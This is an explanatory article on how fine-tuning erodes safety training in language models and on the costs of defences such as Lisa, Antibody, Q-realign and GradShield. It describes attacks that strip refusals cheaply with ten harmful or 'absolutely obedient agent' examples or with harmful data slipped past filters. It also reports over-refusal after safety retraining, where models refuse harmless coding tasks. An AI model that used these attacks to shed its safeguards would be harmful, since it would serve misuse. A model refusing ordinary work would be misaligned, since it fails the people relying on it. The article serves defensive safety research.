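# The Costs of Restoring Safety to Fine-Tuned Language Models

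## How fine-tuning weakens safety and how it is repaired

Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts a finished language model to a particular job, such as sorting customer complaints or answering questions about insurance. Most models that companies fine-tune have already gone through safety training, which teaches them to refuse requests for help with things like building a bomb or committing fraud. Fine-tuning often undoes part of that safety training, even when nothing in the new data is harmful. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to prevent or repair the damage, but most of them require more computing time or memory, or make the model worse at the job it was fine-tuned to do. Researchers disagree about how large these drawbacks are and whether they can be avoided.

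### Safety training, fine-tuning and LoRA

A language model is first trained to predict the next word in a very large body of text. The result, called a pre-trained model, has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Developers turn it into an aligned model by training it to refuse harmful ones.

The plainest way to do that is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. The developer collects prompts together with the answers the model ought to give, and training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until those answers become probable. For safety, the examples are harmful requests paired with safe answers (safety data, for short). For a customer's task they might be insurance questions paired with correct replies. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the objective like this:

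minimise over Δθ: Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here θ stands for the weights of the aligned model and Δθ for the change that fine-tuning makes to them. In example i, sᵢ is the system prompt (standing instructions to the model), uᵢ is the user's message and aᵢ is the target answer. The formula has no term for safety, so training can move any weight in any direction that makes the target answers more likely, even if the same change makes refusals less likely.

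Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one good and one bad. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used version, raises the probability of the good answer relative to the bad one. It measures both probabilities against those of a frozen copy of the starting model, to keep the new model from drifting too far from it. In safety training, the good answer is typically a refusal and the bad one complies with the request.

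Either method can update every weight in the model, which is called full fine-tuning, or train only a small add-on. The usual add-on is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a large weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses W + BA. In Llama-2-7B, the Meta model used in many of the early experiments, a square weight matrix has 4,096 rows and columns, or about 16.8 million entries. A rank-8 LoRA for that matrix trains 65,536 numbers. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* recommends LoRA because it is cheaper and needs less data, but describes full fine-tuning as potentially higher in quality.

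### Who answers for the result

Much of the research assumes that fine-tuning is sold as a service. A provider aligns a model, a customer uploads examples, the provider runs the training on its own machines, and the customer uses the tuned model over the internet. In January 2024 Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, listed OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as companies that offered such customisation or had announced plans to. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide gives a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with fifty. After training, OpenAI tests the new model in 13 categories of harm and blocks its deployment if too many answers in any category fail. Microsoft first screens the customer's data and stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity, then runs a similar test on the tuned model.

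The provider has good reason to check. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey, *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, that the provider can hardly deny responsibility for a harmful answer that comes from its own servers. This holds whether the customer included harmful examples on purpose or never noticed them.

OpenAI closed fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers won't be able to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. But the problem remains, because Google Cloud documents the same service for its Gemini 2.5 models, and anyone with a suitable GPU can fine-tune a model whose developer has published the weights, with no provider to check the result.

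### How safety is lost

In October 2023, Qi and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem by fine-tuning two aligned models on ten harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer, and then testing them on other harmful requests. The share of answers that received the worst possible grade rose from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, then OpenAI's main model open to fine-tuning, and from 0.3% to 50% for Llama-2-7b-Chat, Meta's aligned version of Llama-2-7B. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20. Ten examples that had no toxic content but taught the model that it was an "absolutely obedient agent" did about as much damage to GPT-3.5 Turbo and more to Llama. Both models are long out of date and providers have since added data filters, but most later experiments are variations on this one.

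A real customer's dataset is more likely to hold a few harmful examples among many ordinary ones. The survey by Huang and colleagues charts what happens as the harmful share rises, using measurements from *Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024). For *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu took the version of Llama-2-7B without safety training and aligned it themselves, using safe answers from BeaverTails, a public dataset of harmful questions with both safe and harmful answers. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on 1,000 examples from SST-2, a task in which the model labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and replaced a growing share of those examples with harmful ones. The harmful score below is the percentage of answers to harmful prompts that an automatic judge marked as harmful.

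| Harmful share | 0% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score (%) | 48.6 | 49.8 | 52.6 | 55.2 | 60.0 |
| Accuracy on film reviews (%) | 94.2 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 94.4 | 94.2 |

Safety gets steadily worse while accuracy stays the same, so a customer who tests only the model's performance on its task will see nothing wrong. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) therefore treats such a test as insufficient evidence that safety hasn't declined.

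The table probably understates the danger, though, because the model that Huang and his co-authors aligned themselves was never very safe. Judges flagged almost half of its answers even when the customer's data were clean. Llama-2-7b-Chat started near zero, so its rate of flagged answers had much more room to rise. Huang and his co-authors aligned their own model so that they could track its error on the examples used to align it.

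The loss on the safety data also rises with the harmful share of the fine-tuning data, and so does a quantity called embedding drift. Each attention layer turns its input into a list of numbers, called an internal representation. Embedding drift is the distance between the representations of the safety data before and after fine-tuning. If a layer computes Wx from an input x and fine-tuning changes W by ΔW, the layer now produces Wx + ΔWx, and the drift is the size of ΔWx. Later layers learned to produce refusals from the old representation but now receive a different one.

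Whether drift causes the loss of safety is less certain. In a run that Huang and colleagues tracked for *Vaccine*, drift began to rise at around step 1,000 and the loss on safety data at around step 1,500, which is consistent with drift being the cause but doesn't prove it. *Vaccine* names drift as the cause, while the later survey from the same group calls it only a plausible reason. The survey also reports that as a model trains on harmful examples, its error falls on harmful examples it has never seen. This suggests that, besides forgetting its safety training, the model is learning a general readiness to comply, which would explain why just ten examples can have such a large effect.

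Harmless data are harder to deal with because no filter will catch them, and the evidence on whether they weaken safety seems to conflict. In the experiments behind the survey, fine-tuning on film reviews alone hardly changed the harmful score. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, using Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and helpful answers. After they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples, its attack success rate, roughly the percentage of harmful requests the model fails to refuse, rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. In two copies with additional safety training, the rate rose from 0% to 85.7% and 59.6%.

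Differences in set-up explain most of this. Film reviews require only a one-word label, whereas Alpaca trains the model to do whatever the user asks. Huang and his co-authors trained only a LoRA add-on, using a low learning rate (the size of each training step) chosen partly because it did not change the harmful score. Guo and his co-authors updated every weight, in larger steps. When they switched to LoRA, the standard model's attack success rate was 2.4% after training on the same 100 examples, though 5,000 examples still raised it to 44.8%. Full fine-tuning on those 100 examples also cut the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%. With Meta's recommended settings for Llama-2-7b-Chat, Qi and colleagues saw a milder loss of safety from Alpaca, with the share of worst-grade answers rising from 0.3% to 16.1%. Harmless data can clearly break safety, but the extent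 of the damage depends heavily on how the model is trained.

### Before, during and after

Defences differ mainly in when they act. Some act before fine-tuning, while the provider is still aligning the model, and try to make its safety harder to remove. *Vaccine* is an early defence of this kind. At each step of safety training, it finds the small disturbance to the model's internal representations that would most damage its safe answers, then trains the model to give those answers despite that disturbance.

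An in-training defence changes the fine-tuning run itself. It may mix safety data into the customer's examples, limit how far the weights can move from the aligned model, filter the data, or alter the system prompt. Mixing in safety data is the simplest. When Qi and colleagues added 100 safety examples to 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave worst-grade answers to 23.0% of harmful requests, down from 91.8% without the safety examples but still far above the original model's 1.8%.

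Realignment restores safety to a model that has lost it through fine-tuning. Providers can train the model further on safety data or use a weight edit, which changes the model's parameters directly without ordinary training. Weight edits in the survey by Huang and colleagues include Safe LoRA, which projects the fine-tuning update onto a direction computed from the difference between an aligned model and its unaligned version, and Antidote, which sets to zero the parameters it identifies as harmful. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* notes that, at this stage, the provider may not know which examples did the damage, how they changed the model, or whether the customer will come back with more data. According to the survey, providers don't usually repeat safety training after each fine-tuning job because they expect it to require more computation and reduce task performance.

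The argument over costs is about in-training defences and realignment. Defences that act before fine-tuning are mainly useful as a comparison, because a provider with ten thousand customers runs them once rather than ten thousand times. *Vaccine*, for example, roughly doubles the time of each step of safety training on Llama-2-7B, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds, and adds about 0.1 GB of memory. But its protection is only partial. When 20% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, the model still ended with a harmful score of 56.6%, against 60.0% without *Vaccine*. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) paired attacks and defences from different stages and found that a defence built for one stage rarely held against attacks from another.

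Whenever it is applied, a defence has two goals, which the survey calls resistance and stability. Resistance means that the model is still safe after fine-tuning on the customer's data. Stability means that the model does the customer's task as well, or nearly as well, as it would without the defence. *Antibody* (2026), a defence paper, sets the same two goals. Either goal is easy to achieve alone, since a provider could get perfect resistance by returning the original aligned model, or perfect stability by applying no defence.

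Elastic weight consolidation, an older technique, penalises changes to the weights that mattered most in earlier training. In the *Vaccine* experiments, it held the harmful score at 50.6% regardless of the share of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data, but it also lowered task accuracy. When that share was 20%, accuracy on film reviews was 80.6%, compared with 94.2% for plain fine-tuning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy dropped from 23.4% to 5.8%.

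### What the measures mean

The harmful score is a percentage that depends on which judge classifies the answers. In the *Vaccine* experiments, Huang and colleagues gave each model 500 harmful prompts and used a moderation model to classify the answers. Other papers use GPT-4 to grade each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful) and report the average. Qi and colleagues report both the average grade and the percentage of answers graded 5, which for one damaged model were 4.75 and 88.8%.

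The attack success rate is similar to the harmful score, and papers often treat them as the same measure. Guo and colleagues count the requests whose answers a language model judge classifies as unsafe. Others search the answers for stock refusal phrases. These methods can disagree when a model answers a question about explosives with vague, useless text, which contains no refusal but which a judge may rate as safe. Safety scores may also vary with the random seed, which *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) investigates using 150 fine-tuned checkpoints.

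Task performance is how well the model does what the customer wanted. The score is accuracy for film reviews or mathematics, overlap with a reference text for summaries, and a grade from GPT-4 for open-ended answers. General benchmarks test abilities that the fine-tuning was not supposed to change. MMLU has multiple-choice questions across dozens of academic subjects, BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage, and ARC has school science questions. The safety tax is the loss of general or reasoning ability caused by safety training.

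Over-refusal is the percentage of harmless requests that the model refuses. An example of such a request is a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. Li and colleagues count both over-refusal and the failure to refuse harmful requests as departures from the intended safety policy.

A defence's overhead is the computing resources it needs beyond those for plain fine-tuning. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one GPU, the type of chip that trains these models. Peak memory is the most GPU memory a job uses at any moment, and it determines which hardware can run the job.

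Suppose an insurer fine-tunes an aligned model to classify claims, tests it, finds that it has become less safe, and repairs it with a short round of training on safety data.

| Measure | Aligned model | After fine-tuning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score | 4% | 38% | 6% |
| Attack success rate | 5% | 45% | 8% |
| Task performance | 61% | 88% | 85% |
| MMLU | 65% | 64% | 62% |
| Over-refusal | 6% | 3% | 11% |
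| GPU-hours, running total | – | 4 | 5 |
| Peak memory of the step | – | 38 GB | 44 GB |

The repair removes 32 of the 34 points that fine-tuning added to the harmful score. It also loses 3 of the 27 points that fine-tuning gained on the task, and the safety tax on MMLU is 2 points. Over-refusal ends at 11%, worse than in the model the insurer started with. A paper that reported only the harmful score and task performance would not show this increase. The extra GPU-hour raises the computing bill by a quarter. The extra 6 GB of memory makes no difference on an 80 GB card, though an insurer with a 40 GB card could run the fine-tuning but not the repair.

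## The case that repair costs too much computation

An extra GPU-hour matters little to the insurer in the example above, but a company that sells fine-tuning needs one for every job. Safety datasets are typically large, and Huang and colleagues think going through one again for each request takes too much computation. The same five researchers had already complained in *Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) that in-training defences also run again with every request.

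People who design these defences often share this worry. *Antibody* lists heavy computation as a primary concern about its own method, because the provider must repeat part of the work for each customer. In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that most methods for realigning a model after fine-tuning still need more training or information from the original run, so they don't avoid the computational burden of training either.

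If a defence takes F extra GPU-hours once and c extra GPU-hours per job, then N jobs take F + cN extra GPU-hours. As N grows, cN makes up nearly all of that total.

The survey doesn't quantify "too expensive", but timings in *Antibody* allow a rough estimate. Aligning Llama-2-7B on 4,972 safety examples took 1.00 hour on one A100 GPU, and a plain fine-tuning job, which uses 1,000 examples by default, took 0.26 hours. Repeating all of that safety training after the job would take almost four times as long as the job. Both runs went through their data 20 times, so the ratio mostly reflects the sizes of the two datasets. For a customer with 50,000 examples, the same hour of safety training would add only about 8% to the fine-tuning time. The complaint is therefore strongest for a provider with many customers who have small datasets.

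### Where the extra computation comes from

Mixing safety data into the customer's examples requires no other change to the fine-tuning run, but it makes the run longer. The amount of safety data has to grow with the customer's dataset, as Huang and colleagues note in the survey, so the extra computation grows in proportion. A provider that adds one safety example for every ten customer examples makes each run about 10% longer, whether the customer uploads 1,000 examples or 100,000. If it adds one for every customer example, as Qi and colleagues did in their experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the run takes about twice as long.

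Other defences make each training step slower. A normal step has one forward pass, in which the model processes a batch of examples, and one backward pass, which computes how to change each weight to reduce the error. The defence in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* needs about four pairs of passes per step, two on harmful examples and two on safety data. These extra passes happen only while the provider aligns the model, so they count towards F. Panacea computes a corrective change to the weights during fine-tuning and applies it afterwards. It also needs several pairs of passes per step, but in every customer's run.

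Some methods compare the model in training with a second version of it, so they have to keep both in GPU memory. At two bytes per weight, a second copy of a 7B model (one with seven billion weights) takes about 14 GB. *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (2026) measured this kind of overhead on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a smaller model from Alibaba. The paper's defence, Lookahead, checks safety on a preview of the updated model as well as on the current one. Its memory use peaked at 32.6 GB, 38% more than the 23.7 GB used when mixing in safety data, but each step took only 6% longer (3.16 seconds against 2.98). Mixing in safety data used less memory and time, but the resulting model refused 56.0% of harmless requests, compared with 7.6% after training with Lookahead.

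A defence may also need its own set of examples to work out which data to remove or which parts of the model to change. This adds less computation per model if the provider can reuse the result. SEAL, a filtering method, trains a separate data selector for each customer's dataset, and *Antibody* points out that most of that work is wasted if the provider discards the selector after one job. The repair that Tan and colleagues propose needs a small linear classifier for each layer of the aligned model. Training those classifiers takes about ten minutes on an ordinary processor, and the provider can reuse them for every model it tunes from the same starting point.

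Repair may take the most computation when nobody notices a fault until the model is in use. An in-training defence can't help a model that has already finished training, so the provider has to repeat the fine-tuning on the customer's data with the defence switched on. Tan and colleagues make this one of their main objections to existing methods, and it is a serious one for a provider that discovers a weakness in a thousand deployed models at once.

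### Lisa's attempt to contain the cost

Lisa is an in-training defence designed to provide the benefit of safety data with less computation. The provider trains for K₁ steps on safety data, then K₂ steps on the customer's data, and repeats this cycle until the job ends, rather than mixing the two datasets. Keeping K₁ small saves computation. By default, Lisa takes 100 safety steps for every 900 steps on the customer's data.

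Alternation alone does little with so few safety steps. Huang and colleagues tested it on Llama-2-7B with 5,000 fine-tuning examples, 10% of them harmful and the rest from the film-review task. Plain fine-tuning gave a harmful score of 51.6%. Alternating equally between the datasets lowered it to 46.0%, and the 100/900 split, which takes less computation, lowered it only to 48.4%. The weights moved a long way in each phase, and the researchers suspected that the long task phase moved them too far for the short safety phase to bring them back.

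Lisa therefore adds a penalty for moving, called a proximal term, to both phases:

safety phase: minimise over w: f(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − wₜ‖²

task phase: minimise over w: h(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − w̃ₜ₊₁‖²

Here f is the error on the safety data and h is the error on the customer's data. The weights are wₜ at the end of the previous task phase and w̃ₜ₊₁ at the end of the just-finished safety phase. Each phase trains the weights to reduce its own error, with a penalty of strength ρ for moving far from where the other phase stopped. With ρ = 0 this is plain alternation. If ρ were very large, the weights would hardly leave the aligned model, and the customer would be paying for fine-tuning that had almost no effect.

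The table gives harmful scores from the same film-review setting, with and without the proximal term.

| Safety steps / task steps | 900/100 | 700/300 | 500/500 | 300/700 | 100/900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternation alone (%) | 37.3 | 42.2 | 46.0 | 46.4 | 48.4 |
| With proximal term, ρ = 1 (%) | 35.3 | 37.1 | 37.9 | 39.6 | 40.9 |

With the proximal term, using a tenth of the steps for safety works slightly better than using seven tenths without it. To give the customer 900 task steps, a provider would need 3,000 steps in total with the 700/300 split, but only 1,000 with Lisa's default. Lisa therefore reduces the computation needed for partial protection, though its harmful score of 40.9% is still poor.

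Huang and colleagues measured 125.1 seconds for 1,000 steps with Lisa and 115.5 seconds with plain fine-tuning, an increase of 8.3%. Lisa also used 3.14 GB more memory, because the GPU has to store the weights from the end of the previous phase. They don't consider this a serious concern, since the extra work depends on how many parameters the provider trains and not on how much data the customer sends.

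That is true of memory and time per step, but a larger dataset normally needs more steps, and each one adds overhead. The 8.3% figure also compares equal numbers of steps, although a tenth of Lisa's steps don't train on the customer's data. To keep all 1,000 task steps, a provider would have to run about 1,111 steps, which would take 139 seconds, 20% longer than plain fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues accordingly class Lisa's overhead as proportional to the computation used for fine-tuning, although measurements of its size differ between papers. Lisa reduces the overhead per job, but c still grows with the size of the job.

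### The bill for a thousand jobs

Tan and colleagues compared the overhead of several defences for a 7B model on A6000 GPUs. Plain fine-tuning took 14.5 GPU-hours. Their method, Q-realign, repairs the model while compressing it for deployment, and PTST only changes the system prompt between training and use. The harmful scores in the table are averages over five runs of Llama-2-7b-Chat fine-tuned on Alpaca, with harmful examples making up 0% to 20% of the data. The column for 1,000 jobs multiplies the figure for one job by 1,000.

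| Method | Extra GPU-hours per job | Extra GPU-hours for 1,000 jobs | Peak memory with LoRA (GB) | Peak memory without LoRA (GB) | Average harmful score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | – | – | 28.3 | 68.4 | 37.3 |
| PTST | 0 | 0 | 28.3 | 68.4 | 12.7 |
| Lisa | 2.2 | 2,200 | 29.1 | 71.6 | 14.6 |
| Panacea | 33.8 | 33,800 | 31.1 | 77.3 | 22.4 |
| Q-realign | 1.4 | 1,400 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.6 |

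The thousand jobs themselves take 14,500 GPU-hours. Panacea brings the total to 48,300, more than three times as many, which a provider probably wouldn't accept. Lisa brings it to 16,700 and Q-realign to 15,900, increases of 15% and 10%. At an assumed price of one dollar per GPU-hour, a customer whose job costs $14.50 would pay another $2.20 for Lisa or $1.40 for Q-realign. A provider with thin margins would notice the difference, but it isn't obviously prohibitive.

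Using more computation didn't produce more safety either. Panacea used by far the most and gave the least protection of the four methods, while PTST added none and did slightly better than Lisa. The comparison comes from Q-realign's designers, so their method's lead deserves some caution. They had no such stake in PTST's result, which counts against the view that effective protection must require a lot of computation.

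Q-realign's compute time depends mainly on the model and hardly at all on how long the fine-tuning took, whereas Lisa's grows with the job. If Lisa always adds 15%, both methods add the same amount of compute time to a job of about nine GPU-hours. For a one-hour job, Lisa would add roughly nine minutes, but Q-realign would still need about 1.4 hours. Some of Q-realign's time goes to compression that many providers would do anyway.

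Q-realign's low memory use benefits people who receive a fine-tuned model and want to repair it on modest hardware. It needs only 7.0 GB because it works through the model one layer at a time, and Tan and colleagues report repairing a 7B model in about 40 minutes on a single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. A provider that also does the fine-tuning can't buy smaller machines, because that step takes 28.3 GB with LoRA or 68.4 GB without it.

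Plain fine-tuning of a larger model may already need more memory than the GPU has. Without LoRA, plain fine-tuning of a 9B model needs 81.9 GB and Panacea needs 92.7 GB, so neither fits on an 80 GB card. With LoRA, memory is a smaller obstacle, since Lisa adds 0.8 GB when fine-tuning a 7B model and Panacea adds 2.8 GB.

Discovering a fault late changes the comparison much more. If a provider finds that 1,000 deployed models are unsafe, retraining them all with Lisa takes 16,700 GPU-hours, because it has to repeat the fine-tuning as well. Repairing them with Q-realign takes 1,400. The objection to recurring computation then applies mainly to in-training defences, since a repair that works on finished weights avoids most of that computation.

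### Paying once

A provider could instead spend the computation before any customer arrives. Antibody does this in part. While aligning the model, it adjusts the weights so that harmful examples produce only small gradients, meaning that training on them would barely change the model. During fine-tuning, it also gives suspicious examples less influence. For each request x and the customer's answer y, it computes

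r = log [ π(y | x) / π(refusal | x) ]

where π is the probability that the current model assigns to an answer, and the refusal is a stock sentence such as "I cannot fulfill your request." An aligned model finds a refusal relatively likely when the request is harmful, so r is low. Antibody converts the scores in each batch into weights that add up to one, and examples with low scores then contribute little to the update.

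*Antibody* gives the time for both stages on Llama-2-7B. The same comparison includes Booster, a defence that acts only during alignment. The harmful scores come from fine-tuning on GSM8K, with harmful examples making up 20% of the data.

| Method | Alignment, once (hours) | Fine-tuning, per job (hours) | Harmful score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 1.00 | 0.26 | 23.9 |
| Booster | 5.09 | 0.26 | 9.1 |
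| Antibody | 5.81 | 0.46 | 1.2 |

Antibody therefore adds 4.81 hours once and 0.20 hours per job, or 4.81 + 0.20N hours for N jobs. From the 25th job onwards, the recurring total exceeds the one-off part, and after 1,000 jobs it reaches 200 hours. *Antibody* calls the recurring overhead minimal in one place and particularly concerning in another. Both descriptions are fair, because the overhead is only twelve minutes per job but equals 77% of the time a plain job takes.

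Booster adds a one-time 4.09 hours. By the 21st job, it has added less total time than any defence that adds 0.20 hours per job. Compared with repeating the full hour of safety training after every job, Booster takes less total time from the fifth job and Antibody from the seventh. A commercial service would reach all of these job counts very quickly.

These break-even points depend on a small alignment run, however. Booster and Antibody make alignment five to six times as long, and a commercial developer's safety training takes far more than one hour. If alignment took 1,000 hours and the methods slowed it by the same factors, Antibody would add 4,810 hours, and its break-even point would rise from 24 jobs to about 24,000. The provider would also have to repeat the extra computation for each new base model. A large service might still save computation overall, but a small one that replaces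 its models every few months might not.

Protection that a provider adds before fine-tuning also weakens with more training. *Antibody* fine-tuned Booster's model on datasets of different sizes, each with 20% harmful examples. The harmful score was 1.6% after training on 500 examples, 9.1% after 1,000 and 44.5% after 2,500. *Lisa* reports that Vaccine also loses its effect when a task needs many training steps. Booster takes less computation, but it may offer very little safety for a customer with a few thousand examples.

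### Making the recurring cost small

Using a second model doesn't have to slow down every training step. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses two reference models, one safe and one deliberately made unsafe, and compares the probabilities they assign to the customer's answers. Neither model changes during training, so the provider can run both over the dataset beforehand and save the results.

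For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and about 8,000 mathematics problems, this precomputation took 52 seconds on four H200 GPUs, or about three and a half GPU-minutes. Training the unsafe reference model took another 62 seconds, but the provider needs to do that only once for each base model. A thousand jobs of this size would need about 58 GPU-hours of precomputation. An H200 is much faster than the A6000 that Tan and colleagues used, so these GPU-hours aren't directly comparable with theirs. An and colleagues acknowledge that their method still takes more computation than defences that use one reference model or none, though the amount is small compared with full fine-tuning. Precomputation can't help a method like Lookahead, because its second model changes at every step.

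Another way to save computation is to run a defence only on the fine-tuning jobs that need it. Commercial services already have some of the tools for this. OpenAI and Microsoft test the models they tune, and Huang and colleagues report in the survey that OpenAI and Google also filter harmful examples out of uploaded data. Screening takes little computation because a filter processes each example once and updates no weights.

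But filters make mistakes. According to the survey, one moderation model misses 7.71% of harmful examples and wrongly removes 3.64% of harmless ones. If a customer uploads 5,000 examples and 10% are harmful, that model would remove about 164 harmless examples and let through about 39 harmful ones, more than the ten that were enough to break GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety in 2023.

Even so, a filter may leave much less reason to add a further defence. The *Lisa* experiments tested the same moderation model on film-review data. When 10% of the data was harmful, filtering alone reduced the harmful score from 46.2% to 35.0%, and adding Lisa reduced it only to 34.2%. When 80% was harmful, the score was 43.2% with filtering alone and 35.5% with Lisa added. Most providers probably see mildly contaminated datasets, where Lisa's recurring computation achieved almost nothing beyond what the filter did.

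GradShield, from Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, starts with a safety test. The provider fine-tunes the model as usual and tests it. If the model passes, the customer gets it and the defence has cost almost nothing. If it fails, GradShield scores every example in the dataset by estimating how much training on it would harm safety:

score(x) = g(∇L(θ₀, x)) · ∇S(θ₀)

The first term is the gradient of the training error L on example x, converted by g into the update that the training method would make. The second is the gradient of S, a simple safety measure of how much more likely the model is to begin its answer to a harmful request with "I" (as in "I can't help") than with "Sure". Training moves the weights against the first term, so a high score means that learning from the example would make the model less safe. GradShield removes the high-scoring examples, fine-tunes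 the original aligned model again on the rest, and repeats the test.

Hu and colleagues tested GradShield on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples. The attack success rate was 98% without a defence, 75% after filtering with OpenAI's moderation tool, and 1% with GradShield, which did not make the summaries worse. Scoring the data takes about as long as one epoch of training, a single pass through the dataset, so Hu and colleagues put the overhead at 25% for a typical four-epoch job.

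The 25% covers only the scoring. A job that fails the test also needs a second round of fine-tuning, which takes up to four more epochs. This brings the total computation to the equivalent of up to about nine epochs instead of four, an overhead of up to 125%, and a heavily contaminated dataset may need a third round. A provider's average overhead depends on how many jobs fail. If 5% fail and one repeat is enough, GradShield adds about 6% to the provider's total computation, which is less than Lisa or Q-realign added in the comparison by Tan and colleagues. If half fail, it adds about 60%.

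Failures among honest customers may not be as rare as Hu and colleagues expect. In the Alpaca experiments by Guo and colleagues, a small harmless dataset was enough to break safety under full fine-tuning, though not with LoRA. A service that uses LoRA and gets mostly small, clean datasets could therefore test every model and repair the few that fail, using little computation. A service that offers full fine-tuning might have to repair a large share of its models.

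## The case that safety retraining lowers task performance

Safety retraining can greatly reduce a model's task performance even when it takes very little computation. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) retrained a 32B model on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, which took ten minutes on eight H200 GPUs (about 1.3 GPU-hours). The retraining cut the model's harmful score from 60.4% to 0.8%, but it also cut average accuracy on mathematics and science problems from 63.4% to 32.5%.

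Most of the evidence for losses this large comes from reasoning models, which developers train to write out many intermediate steps before answering. Reasoning is the task these models are trained for, and that training weakens safety much as a customer's fine-tuning does. An insurer's claims classifier does a much narrower task, so the size of its losses may differ.

### How training on refusals can harm a skill

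Safety retraining lowers task performance partly through ordinary forgetting. Its objective has no term for the task, just as the objective of the customer's fine-tuning has no term for safety, so nothing in it keeps retraining from changing the weights that the model uses for the task.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, measured the stable rank of the weight changes when a 14B reasoning model is fully fine-tuned on refusals. Stable rank is roughly the number of independent directions in which a weight matrix changes. It was about 40 to 100 in most layers, although earlier research had found that one or a few directions can control whether a model refuses. They conjecture that the unnecessary changes interfere with the weights behind reasoning, and prove that, in a simplified linear model, full fine-tuning overwrites an old task.

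The wording of the safety data also affects performance. Safety examples usually come from another model or from human writers, and training on them pulls the model towards their style and length, even on questions unrelated to safety. Some of the measured loss may come only from changes in answer format. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on harmful answers, and its accuracy on BoolQ dropped from 85.2% to 66.1%. The model no longer followed the required format in 21.6% of its answers, which caused grading errors. Zhang and colleagues attribute losses they saw when repairing models with LoRA to the same problem.

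A reasoning model may also learn to stop reasoning too early, especially if every safety example contains only one sentence of reasoning. *Safety Tax* illustrates this with a question about a Spanish swear word. The original model wrote more than 700 words of reasoning and found the word. After retraining on refusals with long reasoning, it wrote a few hundred words and gave a wrong answer. After retraining on refusals with one-sentence reasoning, it wrote one sentence and refused. However, this is only one question, and the retraining would push any model to refuse it, so it provides little evidence of how long the models reason about mathematics.

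Refusals can also spread to harmless requests. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that a reasoning model often refused ordinary programming exercises after full fine-tuning on refusals. The standard test software had hidden this by starting each answer with a line that introduced a Python script, which pushed the model into writing code, so they removed the line to make the test fair. The model could evidently still program to some extent, so a low coding score may partly reflect refusals rather than lost skill, though either makes the model less useful to someone who wants code.

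### The safety tax in early 2025

*Safety Tax* follows a simplified version of the process that DeepSeek described for its R1 model. A developer first trains an ordinary language model to reason, then trains it again on safety data. Huang and colleagues skipped the first step by downloading three finished reasoning models: s1.1-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and LIMO-32B. They list the same 32B Qwen model as the starting point for all three.

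For the second stage they used full fine-tuning, with five passes through 1,000 examples from one of two datasets. DirectRefusal, which they built, pairs each harmful request with the same thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, the refusals follow long reasoning about the request and its possible consequences.

The table gives the results for s1.1-32B. AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and MATH500 has 500 mathematics problems. The harmful score comes from 1,000 BeaverTails prompts.

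| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA (%) | MATH500 (%) | Average (%) | Harmful score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal made the model safer than SafeChain did but reduced its reasoning accuracy more. It lowered the harmful score by 59.6 points and average accuracy by 30.9 points, leaving the model less accurate than it was before reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7.1 points, but it lowered the harmful score by only 29.6 points, and almost a third of the answers were still harmful. SafeChain's loss on AIME amounts to three of the test's 30 problems and could be due to chance, but DirectRefusal's drop is too large on all three tests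 for chance to explain.

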